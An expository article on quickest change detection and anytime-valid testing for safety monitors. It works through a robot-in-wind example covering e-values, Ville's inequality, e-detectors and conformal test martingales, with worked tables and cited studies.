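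Rules that come arbitrarily close to this optimum use a statistic like that of Shiryaev-Roberts, but the amount added at each step and the threshold can vary over time. In one example with binary data, Tajer proved that the best rule is strictly better than any constant-threshold version of Shiryaev-Roberts, even one with a head start. But the gain over the older tests is probably too small to matter at the run lengths a safety monitor needs.

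### The price of a lifetime guarantee

A lifetime guarantee is harder to afford, because the monitor has a fixed allowance of false-alarm probability to spread over an unlimited future. Suppose the allowance is 5%. Divide the first T moves into stretches of d moves each. The chances of a false alarm in these stretches add up to at most 5%, so in at least one of them the chance is no more than 5% × d/T. If the wind starts at the beginning of that stretch, the earlier counting argument applies, and the monitor needs roughly log(T/0.05) / KL moves to catch it. For the robot this gives:

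| Wind starts around move | Delay with a 5% lifetime limit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 105 moves |
| 10,000 | 130 moves |
| 1,000,000 | 179 moves |
| 1,000,000,000 | 253 moves |

Under a lifetime guarantee, the detection delay grows without limit as the change comes later, so the worst-case delay is unbounded for every monitor. Tartakovsky calls the minimax solution infeasible for this reason and instead averages the delay over a prior for the change time. The resulting rule is like Shiryaev's, but the posterior probability needed to raise an alarm increases with time. When α is small enough, the average delay is about log(1/α) / KL, because the extra delay for late changes averages out to a constant.

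For late changes, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that log T / KL is the best possible rate under a lifetime limit, just as log γ / KL is under a limit on the ARL, and they constructed tests that achieve both. The designer of a real monitor must also choose in advance how to divide the false-alarm allowance among the possible start times. In one of their experiments, the share for start time k is proportional to k^−1.1. With those shares and a 5% limit, the robot's monitor would need about 165 moves to detect a wind that starts at move 10,000, instead of the ideal 130.

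In practice the delay grows slowly with T. At one move per second, a billion moves take about 32 years, and a wind that starts then takes about four minutes to detect, compared with a little over two minutes for one that starts in the third hour. The plain running total of log likelihood ratios also has a lifetime guarantee, but its delay grows in proportion to T. A monitor that spreads its false-alarm allowance sensibly avoids nearly all of that delay. If the operators will scrap the robot after a million moves, they can guarantee a bounded delay, since there are no later changes to catch.

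### Is the average run length informative?

A monitor can have a high average run length to a false alarm (ARL) and still often raise false alarms early. Suppose a monitor tosses a coin before the first move, then raises an alarm at move 1 on heads and at move 1,999 on tails. Its ARL is 1,000, but half its runs end in a false alarm at the first move. Even a sensible test raises many of its false alarms early. In *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016), a study of patients after heart attacks, a threshold with an ARL of about 180 measurements gave a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60. Reducing that chance to 5% required an ARL of about 1,200.

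In 2008 the statistician Yajun Mei raised a deeper objection, questioning whether the ARL is always an informative criterion. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* describes Mei's examples, in which the ARL is infinite although the detection delay is finite. This can happen when conditions before the change can differ from one case to another. Suppose half of a fleet of robots work on dry floors, where the monitor raises a false alarm once in a billion moves, and the other half work on damp floors, where it raises one every 200 moves. The ARL over the whole fleet is about 500 million moves, even though the monitor is useless to the operators of the robots on damp floors.

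A high ARL makes early false alarms unlikely for tests such as CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts when observations are independent and the threshold is high, because the wait for a false alarm is then approximately exponential. An exponential distribution is determined by its mean, so *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* calls the ARL "an exhaustive performance metric". With an ARL of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% in the first 100 moves and 50% by move 6,900.

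Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives a guarantee that does not need independence for a class of statistics called e-detectors, which includes CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts. If such a statistic has threshold b, the chance of a false alarm by move t is at most t/b. For Shiryaev-Roberts, this follows because the statistic rises by 1 on average per calm move, so it is unlikely to reach a threshold far above t by move t. The coin-tossing monitor violates this bound at its first move.

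The definition that Ramdas uses partly answers Mei's objection. It takes the ARL in the worst calm world that the model admits, instead of averaging over all such worlds, so the fleet's ARL would be 200. This suits a robust model, but it does not help if the designers left the damp floors out of the uncertainty set.

One can also limit the maximum probability of a false alarm within any m successive observations. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes this criterion and cites a 1998 proof by Tze Leung Lai that, with a suitable m, it is stricter than a limit on the ARL. Tartakovsky notes that under such a limit, CUSUM and a variant of Shiryaev-Roberts are asymptotically optimal for every change time, not only the worst one. A limit such as "at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week" is also easier for an operator to act on than an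 ARL.

### When no monitor can be fast enough

Whether a detection delay is safe depends on how soon harm can happen. If the robot walks past its ledge once every 1,000 moves, a delay of 98 moves leaves roughly a one in ten chance that it reaches the ledge before the alarm. It will almost certainly do so if it works beside the ledge all day.

The extreme case is a wind that rises just as the robot reaches the ledge, where three slips in a row mean a fall. The strongest evidence of wind that three moves can give is three slips, which are 1.8³ = 5.8 times as probable in wind as in calm. So whatever rule a monitor uses, it is at most 5.8 times as likely to raise an alarm during three windy moves as during three calm ones. If its ARL is 1,000, then at some moments its chance of a false alarm in the next three moves is at most 3 in 1,000, because otherwise false alarms would come sooner on average.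 If the wind starts at such a moment, the chance of an alarm within three moves is at most 1.7%, while the chance of a fall is 9.1%.

Safety engineers also need to know how long detection can take in bad cases. With a threshold of 6.9, the robot's CUSUM takes about 70 moves on average to detect the wind, but in a few percent of cases it takes more than 150. *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) therefore studies the latency, the delay that a monitor exceeds with no more than a chosen small probability. Its test is a CUSUM whose threshold rises with the logarithm of time, so the mission length need not be known in advance. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a lower bound on the latency for a mission of T observations with false-alarm probability δ. To first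 order, the bound is (log T + log 1/δ) / KL, which is 147 moves for the robot on a mission of 10,000 moves with a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the robot is likely to fall within 50 moves of the wind's arrival, even a better test will not reliably detect the wind in time.

Operators can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms, but it takes many more. To cut the robot's average delay to 20 moves, they would have to accept a false alarm about every 150 moves. A more informative sensor helps much more, because the whole delay is divided by the KL divergence. If the robot carried a wind gauge whose readings rose by two standard deviations when the wind started, each reading would contribute a divergence of 2, more than twenty times that of a move. By Lorden's formula, about five readings would then be enough at a run length of 10,000. With ten readings per move, the alarm would usually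 come before the first slip.

The operators could also gain time by keeping the robot several cells from the ledge, so that a fall takes many slips instead of three. If neither measure is possible, the proof itself has to hold in the windy world. For instance, the designers could widen the model's uncertainty set to include a slip rate of 0.45.

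## How can a test stay valid however long it runs?

If the robot's model is right, the running likelihood ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the robot never stops moving. By contrast, anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will typically see it fall below 5% sooner or later, even if the model is right. The simplest explanation treats the test as a series of bets, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Jean Ville's work in 1939.

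### A fair bet against the model

A bookmaker could sell tickets on the robot's next move at prices set by the robot's model. A ticket that pays 1 if the move is a slip would cost 0.25, and one that pays 1 if the move is clean would cost 0.75. A bettor who suspects wind starts with 1 unit of money and, before each move, spends all the money they have on tickets, 45% on a slip and 55% on a clean move. A slip then multiplies the bettor's money by 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8, and a clean move multiplies it by 0.55 / 0.75 = 0.733. These are the two likelihood ratios from the robot's CUSUM, and they average 1 if the slip rate is 0.25, so the bet is fair.

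The multiplier is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is right. A large e-value is evidence against the model, because someone who bets at fair odds rarely multiplies their money many times.

The bettor reinvests everything at each move, so the wealth is the product of all the multipliers so far. In the eleven-move example, with six slips and five clean moves, it is 1.8⁶ × 0.733⁵ = 7.2 units. Statisticians call such a wealth process a test martingale. It starts at 1 and never falls below zero, and if the model is right, its expected value after the next move equals its present value. The bettor may change the stakes from move to move based on everything seen so far, as long as they are chosen before the outcome is seen. The prices may change too, for instance if the model gives a different slip rate in each cell.

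### Why the bettor rarely gets rich

Suppose the bettor quits on reaching 20 units. Quitting is equivalent to making bets that multiply the wealth by 1 whatever happens. Those bets are also fair, so the bettor's expected wealth after n moves is still 1. Let p be the probability that the bettor has reached 20 units by move n. The wealth is at least 20 in those cases and never negative, so the expected wealth is at least 20p. Therefore 20p ≤ 1, and p is at most 1 in 20. This is true for every n, so the probability of ever reaching 20 units is also at most 1 in 20.

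By the same argument, with 1/α in place of 20, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the model is right. This result is called Ville's inequality. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) applies it to models of nerve-cell activity, where one can reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth exceeds 20.

The bound is slightly loose for the robot. Each slip multiplies the wealth by 1.8, so the bettor usually quits with somewhat more than 20 units, and the true probability of reaching 20 is about 4%. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* treats this overshoot as minor in practice.

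An operator can check the wealth after every move without invalidating the test, because the proof already assumes that the bettor does so. The operator can also stop at any time without invalidating it, whether because the shift is over or because the wealth is high. Stopping is the same as switching to the bet that pays 1, so the expected wealth at that moment is at most 1. The decision to stop may depend on anything the operator knows at the time, but not on future moves. An e-process is any sequence of statistics whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one chooses to stop. Every test martingale is an e-process, and Ville's inequality holds for all e-processes.

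Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated two-group studies with no true effect and 100 interim looks at the data. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced false positives in 37.6% of the studies, compared with 2.2% for an anytime-valid e-value procedure. The 2.2% rate is well below the theoretical limit of 5%, presumably in part because that limit holds for any number of looks and the studies ended after 100.

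It is a mistake to report the highest wealth so far as the current e-value. If the bettor's wealth rises to 12 and falls back to 2, the e-value is now 2. The reciprocal of the peak, 1/12, is still a valid p-value at any time, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the wealth ever climbs that high if the null hypothesis is true. For the same reason, an alarm at 20 stands even if the wealth drops afterwards.

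### E-values and p-values

If the model is right, a p-value falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time, and an e-value averages at most 1. The reciprocal of an e-value is always a valid p-value, but often a weak one. For example, the fixed-sample test of a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time rejects fairness at 154 heads in 280 tosses. Ramdas and Wang point out that the likelihood ratio at that count is only 0.96, so the test rejects fairness even though the record is slightly more probable for the fair coin. A bettor who looked only once, after 280 tosses, would need 162 heads to have at least 20 units. The biased coin produces that many heads about 79% of the time, while the fixed-sample test detects the bias 95% of the time. The fixed-sample test is therefore better when it is known in advance that there will be exactly one look.

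E-values are more useful than p-values when the amount of data isn't known in advance. Suppose two trials of the robot each give a p-value of 0.2. Their product is 0.04, but if the model is right, the product of two independent p-values is that small about 17% of the time, so 0.04 is not a valid p-value. Two e-values of 5 multiply to 25, which is a valid e-value even if the operators ran the second trial only because the first looked promising.

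Researchers often collect data in batches and check the results along the way. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* describes a psychology experiment on "power posing" in which the team tested about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect as it went. The lead author later disavowed the finding and gave this checking as one of the reasons. If the team had computed an e-value for each batch, it could have multiplied them together and stopped at any time with the test still valid.

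### The best bet

If the model is wrong, the bettor wants the wealth to grow quickly. Wealth is a product of one multiplier per move, so its logarithm is a sum, and the growth rate is the average log multiplier per move. With a growth rate of g, the wealth reaches 1/α after about log(1/α) / g moves. The table compares several stakes when the wind has blown since the first move and the true slip rate is 0.45.

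| Share of wealth on a slip | Multiplier after a slip | Multiplier after a clean move | Growth rate | Moves to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |
| 35% | 1.40 | 0.867 | 0.073 | 41 |
| 45% | 1.80 | 0.733 | 0.094 | 32 |
| 60% | 2.40 | 0.533 | 0.048 | 62 |
| 70% | 2.80 | 0.400 | −0.041 | never in about 25% of runs |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | −∞ | never in about 91% of runs |

Staking a share f on a slip amounts to predicting that the slip rate is f. The growth rate is then 0.094 minus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the true rate from f, which is zero only when the prediction is right. So the best bet is the likelihood ratio of the true distribution to the model. Its growth rate is 0.094, the KL divergence of the true distribution from the model, which also sets the speed of a CUSUM. Ramdas and Wang prove more generally that when the model is a single distribution and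 the alternative is a single known one, no e-process has a higher expected log wealth than the likelihood ratio at any stopping time that is finite with probability one under the alternative.

A bettor who correctly suspects wind can still lose money in the long run by staking too much, as the 70% row shows. Large swings take the wealth to 20 at some point in about three runs out of four, but a bettor who never quits ends up with almost nothing. Staking everything on a slip gives the highest *expected* wealth, 1.8¹⁰ or about 357 units after ten windy moves. But the bettor has any money left only if the robot slipped all ten times, which happens once in about 2,900 attempts. This is why the theory maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a criterion that J. L. Kelly Jr. popularised in 1956.

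Investors who doubt their own forecasts often stake only half of what Kelly's rule recommends. For the robot, this means a 35% stake, with which it needs 41 moves instead of 32 in the expected wind. But if the wind raises the slip rate only to 0.35, the robot's money grows six times as fast with the half stake as with the full one.

### When the bettor has already lost

The figure of 32 moves holds only if the model was wrong from the start. The bettor's log wealth is the running total of the log likelihood ratios, so after 1,000 calm moves it is about −86, which leaves about 10⁻³⁷ units. The expected wealth is still exactly 1, but almost all of it comes from extremely improbable runs of slips. If the wind starts then, the bettor needs about 940 more moves to reach 20 units.

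In betting terms, CUSUM avoids the problem by topping up the bettor's money to 1 unit whenever it falls below 1. These free top-ups make the game unfair in the bettor's favor, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

### Dividing the money among start times

The bettor can keep the lifetime guarantee by dividing the original unit among many accounts. Account s does nothing until move s and then bets like the original bettor. It can receive a share of 1/(s(s+1)), since these shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. Every account makes only fair bets, so the total is a test martingale, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 20 is still at most 5%.

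If the wind starts after 1,000 calm moves, account 1,001 holds about one millionth of a unit, a log wealth of −13.8. For this account to reach 20 units on its own, its log wealth has to grow by 13.8 + 3.0 = 16.8, which takes about 180 moves. Accounts that started a few moves earlier or later are also growing, so the alarm tends to come somewhat sooner.

The choice of shares makes a difference. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, suggest shares proportional to 1/(s(1 + log s)²), which shrink more slowly. For the robot, the approximate delays are:

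| Wind starts after | Single bettor | Shares of 1/(s(s+1)) | Shares proportional to 1/(s(1 + log s)²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 moves | 940 | 180 | 155 |
| 10,000 moves | 9,200 | 230 | 185 |
| 1,000,000 moves | 910,000 | 325 | 240 |

If the change comes at move T, the bettor has to make up about 2 log T on the log scale before the account can show a profit with the first set of shares, and log T plus a much smaller term with the second. No set of shares can remove the log T, because every monitor with a lifetime guarantee takes longer to detect later changes.

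### A new bettor at every move

Operators who can tolerate an occasional false alarm can give a full unit to a new bettor at every move, instead of dividing one unit among all the start times. After t moves they have given out t units, and if the model is right, the bettors' expected total wealth is at most t.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, turned this idea into a general method. An e-detector is a nonnegative statistic M for which, if nothing has changed,

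E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

at every stopping time τ. In words, the expected value of M when one stops is at most the expected number of moves until then. A monitor that raises an alarm when M reaches b then has an average run length (ARL) of at least b. The proof takes one line: at the alarm time T, M is at least b, so b ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T]. If there is some chance that a false alarm never comes, the ARL is infinite and the claim is trivially true.

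Let L_t be the multiplier at move t. The two standard e-detectors are

- Shiryaev-Roberts: M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1),
- CUSUM: M_t = L_t × max(M_{t−1}, 1),

both starting from M_0 = 0. The Shiryaev-Roberts form is the total wealth of all the bettors, and the CUSUM form is the wealth of the richest. With the likelihood ratio as the multiplier, they are the classical procedures, and the usual CUSUM statistic is the logarithm of M whenever M is above 1.

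To prove that the Shiryaev-Roberts form is an e-detector, consider the bettor who starts at move j. This bettor takes part only if monitoring lasts until move j, and the operators know before the move whether it does. Given everything up to that point, the bettor's expected wealth when monitoring ends is at most 1. The bettors' expected total wealth is therefore at most the sum, over all j, of the probability that monitoring lasts until move j, which equals the expected number of moves monitored. The CUSUM form is never larger than the Shiryaev-Roberts form, so it is an e-detector too.

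The proof requires only that each multiplier have an expected value of at most 1 given the past. The observations may therefore depend on each other, and their distribution may keep changing, as long as the model allows it. Shin and colleagues used this to monitor the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, from 2010 to 2018, to detect when the team's average points margin rose from −1 or worse to better than +1. They assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points. With the threshold at 1,000, which guarantees an ARL of more than ten regular seasons, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team.

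A threshold of b can be very conservative for the CUSUM form. If the bettors never bet, every multiplier is 1, so the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic rises by 1 per move and reaches b at move b, while the CUSUM statistic stays at 1. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts form when operators don't know the calm distribution well enough to lower the CUSUM threshold by simulation.

### When no single bet is fair

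In the basketball example, the null hypothesis includes countless distributions, and the bet must not favour the bettor under any of them. One simple bet that works multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(x + 1), where x is the margin and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1/79. This multiplier is never negative, because x is at least −80, and its expected value is at most 1 whenever the average margin is −1 or lower. The wealth then stays level or falls on average, which makes it a test supermartingale. A similar bet works for the robot's robust model, with the odds set for its highest admissible slip rate, 0.35.

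For some null hypotheses no such bet exists. Suppose the operators want to test whether the robot's slip rate is constant, without specifying the rate. A bet has to be fair for every possible constant rate. The rate could be 1, so the multiplier after a slip can't exceed 1. It could also be 0, so the multiplier after a clean move can't exceed 1 either. The bettor can therefore never gain, even from a record with 12 slips in the first 50 moves and 23 in the next 50, which is clearly some evidence that the rate has changed.

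The solution is to play a separate betting game against each constant rate on the same data and count only the smallest wealth. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes an e-process as the minimum wealth across many simultaneous betting games. It is valid because the minimum can't exceed the wealth in the game against the true rate, and that game is fair.

Suppose a bettor had decided in advance to predict a slip rate of 0.25 for the first 50 moves and 0.45 for the next 50. On the record above, this bettor ends with about 172 units in the game against a constant rate of 0.25, but 14.4 in the game against 0.35, the hardest rate to beat. The e-process is therefore 14.4, below the 20 needed for an alarm at the 5% level.

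Operators need an e-process when the null hypothesis includes so many distributions that any bet fair under all of them is useless. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* gives two standard examples, testing whether observations are exchangeable (every ordering is equally probable) and testing whether a density is log-concave (its logarithm is concave). The paper also describes the alternative of hiding part of the data from the bettor, in which case stopping rules must depend only on what the bettor can see.

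### Which monitors are e-detectors?

Any test that limits its lifetime false-alarm probability to α is equivalent to raising an alarm when some e-process reaches 1/α. That e-process is 0 until the test raises its alarm and 1/α from then on. When there is no change, its expected value at any stopping time is at most α × 1/α = 1, as an e-process requires. Ramdas proved that not every monitor with a guaranteed ARL can be expressed through an e-detector in this way.

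What they do cover is a narrower class. Ramdas proves that an alarm time T is the moment when some e-detector reaches b if and only if

P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ] / b

for every stopping time σ, when nothing has changed. Here σ is the time at which an observer stops watching, and it may depend on the data. An ARL of at least b follows from this condition but does not imply it. A coin-tossing monitor with alarms at move 1 on heads and at move 7 on tails has an ARL of 4, but it breaks the condition at move 1, where the limit is 1/4.

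The condition is also stricter than a limit on the chance of a false alarm by each fixed move, as another of Ramdas's examples shows. The monitor tosses a coin at move 1. On heads, it raises its alarm at a random move from 1 to 5, and on tails it raises it at move 20. The chance of an alarm by move t is at most t/10 for every t, and the ARL is 11.5. But an observer who sees the coin can watch until move 5 on heads and leave after move 1 on tails. This observer watches for 3 moves on average and sees an alarm half the time, but the condition with b = 10 allows at most 30%.

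To cover all monitors with an ARL of at least b, Ramdas defines a weak e-detector, whose inequality has to hold only at the times when the statistic itself crosses a threshold. Every such monitor comes from a weak e-detector, but weak e-detectors can become invalid when averaged. For example, the monitor that alarms at move 1 or 7 depending on a coin flip and a second one that reverses the coin each correspond to a weak e-detector that jumps from 0 to 4 at its alarm. The average of the two is always 2 at move 1, so a threshold of 2 gives a false alarm at the first move every time. Ordinary e-detectors remain valid when averaged, which designers rely on to combine several bets when they don't know what the change will look like.

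Dropping the stricter condition allows somewhat faster detection of early changes. Ramdas constructs a chart for normal data with an ARL of 100 and a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation. If the mean has shifted by one standard deviation from the start, the chart detects the shift at the first observation with probability 39%, whereas no rule based on an ordinary e-detector with b = 100 can exceed 9%. However, its worst-case delay is 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for a chart with a constant threshold. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also supplements the ARL requirement with limits on false alarms by fixed times.

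These theorems cover only validity, not how well a monitor detects changes. A monitor that ignores the robot and always raises an alarm at move b satisfies the strict condition, so it counts as an e-detector. The statistic in the proofs is also 0 until the alarm, so it doesn't show operators how the evidence is building up. Building a useful monitor still requires finding good bets.

Ramdas's proof also works with other measures of time. An e-process has a fixed budget of 1, while an e-detector's budget grows by 1 with every move. If the robot switches on its wind gauge only occasionally, its operators can let the budget grow with each reading instead. The false-alarm limit then depends on how many readings they expect to take.

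## How can a change be detected when the normal distribution is unknown?

The tests described so far take the probabilities of normal observations from the world model, but for some signals nobody knows those probabilities. For example, the robot could record the gap between its predicted and actual position after each move, even though the model doesn't give the probabilities of different gap sizes. Conformal tests can monitor a signal like this because they use only the order in which its values arrive.

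One approach is to assume that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, whatever the distribution. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had picked a distribution at random once and then drawn every observation independently from it. If the wind starts halfway through, the large gaps collect at the end of the record, and the orderings are no longer equally probable.

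### Ranking each new observation

The operators first choose a score for how strange an observation is, which here is simply the size of the gap. The conformal p-value of the newest observation is its rank among all n scores so far, itself included:

p = (number of larger scores + θ × number of equal scores) / n,

where θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the first nine gaps were 12, 7, 15, 9, 11, 8, 14, 10 and 6 millimetres and the tenth is 13. Two gaps are larger and only the new one equals itself, so with θ = 0.4 the p-value is 2.4/10 = 0.24. A tenth gap of 20 millimetres would have given 0.04.

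If the gaps are exchangeable, the tenth is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and θ spreads each rank evenly over a tenth of the interval, so the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. The p-values are also independent. For example, three different gaps can arrive in six orders. The second gap has two possible ranks among the first two, the third has three possible ranks among all three, and each of the six combinations of ranks belongs to exactly one order. Since the orders are equally probable, so are the combinations, and the two ranks are independent. The same counting works for any number of observations.

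A conformal test can't detect a wind that has blown since the first move, because the whole record is then exchangeable. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) point this out in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*. Operators can avoid this problem by starting the sequence with calibration data collected under conditions they trust.

### Two ways to bet

If the p-values are uniform, a bet that multiplies the bettor's wealth by f(p) is fair whenever f averages 1 between 0 and 1. The product of these multipliers is a conformal test martingale. If nothing changes, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality.

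The power rule uses f(p) = εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1, so f(p) is large when p is very small. The best ε depends on the change, so a common version, the mixture rule, averages over all values of ε.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses the Simple Jumper, which splits the wealth equally among three accounts. One bets on small p-values with f(p) = 1.5 − p, one bets on large ones with f(p) = 0.5 + p, and one doesn't bet. Before each observation, the method pools 1% of the money in each account and divides the pool equally among the three. If the direction of the change reverses, the account that now has the right bet therefore still has some money to bet with.

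| p-value | Power rule with ε = 0.5 | Jumper's account for small p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 1.49 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The power rule catches a few extreme observations well, but it loses wealth if the p-values become unusually large. The jumper suits a moderate, lasting shift in either direction, though no single observation can raise its wealth by more than half. The jumper detects only changes in the average p-value, as Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) explains in *Betting on Moments*. If the robot's errors to the left and right both grow, and the score is the signed error, the p-values cluster near 0 and 1 while their average stays at 0.5. For such cases, Hallberg Szabadváry adds bets with higher-degree polynomials. One of them, 1 + (6p² − 6p + 1), doubles the wealth when p is 0 or 1 and halves it when p is 0.5.

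### Why the bettor may see only the p-values

As the previous section showed, someone who sees every slip and clean move can't make a useful fair bet against a constant but unknown slip rate. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves this for all exchangeable yes-or-no data. A test martingale that uses the full data and is valid under every exchangeable distribution can never rise, so it can't detect anything.

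The conformal bettor avoids this problem by seeing only the p-values, not the gaps themselves. Suppose gaps are usually about 10 millimetres but the first is 2. The second gap is then almost certain to be larger, which would put its p-value below 0.5, so anyone who has seen the first gap could profit even in calm air. The conformal bettor doesn't know that the first gap was small. For that bettor the second gap is equally likely to be larger or smaller, so the bet is fair.

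This restricts the operators too. If they look at the raw data to decide when to stop monitoring, the wealth at that moment may not be a valid e-value, although the limit on the chance of it ever reaching 20 still holds. Learning the score from past observations can also cause problems. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an extreme example for measurements that never repeat exactly, in which the score is 0 for every value already seen and 1 for any other. The newest observation then always ranks as the strangest, whether or not anything has changed. Operators can safely learn a score from a separate dataset or from earlier p-values.

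A test that uses the full data needs an e-process instead, as in the previous section. Ramdas and colleagues construct one for yes-or-no data. It will eventually detect, for example, that one slip makes the next more likely.

### When the wind becomes normal

After the wind starts, windy moves join the comparison group, so later windy moves look less strange. For example, suppose a slip counts as stranger than a clean move. After 100 calm moves with 25 slips, a slip gets a random p-value between 0 and about 0.25, and a clean move gets a higher one. A bettor can multiply the wealth by 1.8 when the p-value is below 0.25 and by 0.733 otherwise, the same multipliers as in the likelihood-ratio bet.

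When the wind starts, 45% of the p-values fall below 0.25. After 100 windy moves, 70 of the 200 moves on record are slips, so a slip's p-value can be anywhere up to 0.35, and only 32% of the p-values fall below 0.25, too few for the bettor to break even. A bettor with 1 unit when the wind started typically peaks at about 9 units after about 60 windy moves and then loses money. With 1,000 calm moves on record, the same bettor reaches 20 units after about 34 windy moves, compared with 32 for someone who knew the calm slip rate from the start.

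Better bets help only up to a point. With 100 calm moves on record, even a bettor who adjusted the stakes perfectly would typically end up with about 5,000 units, however long the wind lasted. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that such a ceiling is unavoidable if the test must be valid for every calm distribution. For any fixed number of calm observations, there are changes that a test with a 5% lifetime limit on false alarms detects hardly more than 5% of the time. This is because 100 calm moves followed by endless wind differ from endless wind only in the first 100 moves, and more windy data can't add to what is known about calm air.

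Like the single bettor in the previous section, a conformal bettor loses wealth while nothing changes, which delays detection. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the jumper's median wealth after a million ordinary observations was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. In one example from Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the delay of a standard conformal martingale is at least about 9% of the number of observations before the change, so a change after a million observations goes undetected for at least about 90,000 more.

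Vovk and colleagues recommend CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts versions for this reason, but Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that these can also be slow: their delays can grow like the square root of the average run length. One cause is that during calm periods the money drifts to whichever account loses least, which may be the wrong one for the change that comes. CUSUM resets the total wealth but not how it is divided among the accounts.

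The paper's own method starts a new bettor at every observation and spreads that bettor's money over the full range of bets. It also learns the score, by treating the ranks that were most common in one short block of data as the strangest in the next. It reaches the best possible rates under both kinds of false-alarm limit without knowing the distribution before or after the change. The proof requires the stretch of data before the change to be long compared with the detection delay.

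They tested a simpler version, with a fixed score and a fixed bet, on Gaussian data whose mean rose from 0 to 1.2 standard deviations. They set the false-alarm limit at 5% and ran 50 streams for each change time, monitoring each stream until six times the change time.

| Calm observations before the change | Streams in which the restarted method detected the change | Its median delay | Streams in which an ordinary conformal mixture did |
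|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | no detection | 0% |
| 500 | 68% | 37.5 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 37 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 34.5 | 0% |

In the first row, restarting makes up for the lost wealth but not for erosion, because the new bettors still use the same contaminated comparison group. In the last row, the ideal delay for someone who knew both distributions would be about 15 observations. Not knowing them, together with an imperfect bet, roughly doubled the delay in this experiment.

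Another option is to compare every new observation with a fixed reference dataset, which data collected after the change can't contaminate. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) bounds the expected detection delay of such a test for any shift that is detectable against its reference data. However, if the reference dataset is unrepresentative, normal observations can look abnormal indefinitely.

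### Red wine after white

Vovk and colleagues tested conformal monitoring on a dataset of wines with quality ratings. They trained an algorithm on 1,000 white wines to predict the ratings, calibrated it on another 1,000, and then switched to 1,000 red wines. They repeated this 1,000 times with the Simple Jumper and an alarm threshold of 100, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

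| Strangeness score | Median delay (red wines) |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 |
| Rating minus prediction, neural network | 55 |
| Rating minus prediction, random forest | 70 |
| Size of the error only, neural network | 88 |
| Size of the error only, random forest | 222 |

Replacing the plain threshold with CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts, at much higher thresholds, changed these delays by less than 10%, so the score mattered far more than the alarm rule. The change also came early, before the jumper had lost much wealth. Erosion appeared in a related experiment with 1,100 calibration wines, where one of three martingales based on the size of the error stopped growing about 900 wines after the switch, as the red wines became what Vovk and colleagues call "a new normal".

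The ideal score for detecting a change is the likelihood ratio, which depends on the new distribution as well as the old one. The model that predicts the old data best may therefore not give a good score for detection. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that some changes leave the p-values exactly uniform even when the score comes from a perfect predictor of the old data.

### Adapting to harmless shifts

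The quickest score in the wine experiment doesn't use the ratings, so it raises an alarm whenever the mix of wines changes, even if the predictions are still good. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection. The tool still works if more young adults arrive, because it was trained on many such patients, but if a new microbe makes sepsis more common among children, its predictions are wrong and it needs retraining.

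Their monitor runs two martingales. One tests only the inputs, such as the patients' ages. When it detects a change, the monitor trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. The main martingale then weights the comparison group by these estimates. Suppose that in the robot example the gaps of 15, 14 and 13 millimetres all occurred on carpet, and that carpet has become three times as common relative to other floors. Those three gaps now have weight 3 and the other seven have weight 1, so the p-value of the newest gap rises from 0.24 to (3 + 3 + 0.4 × 3)/16 = 0.45.

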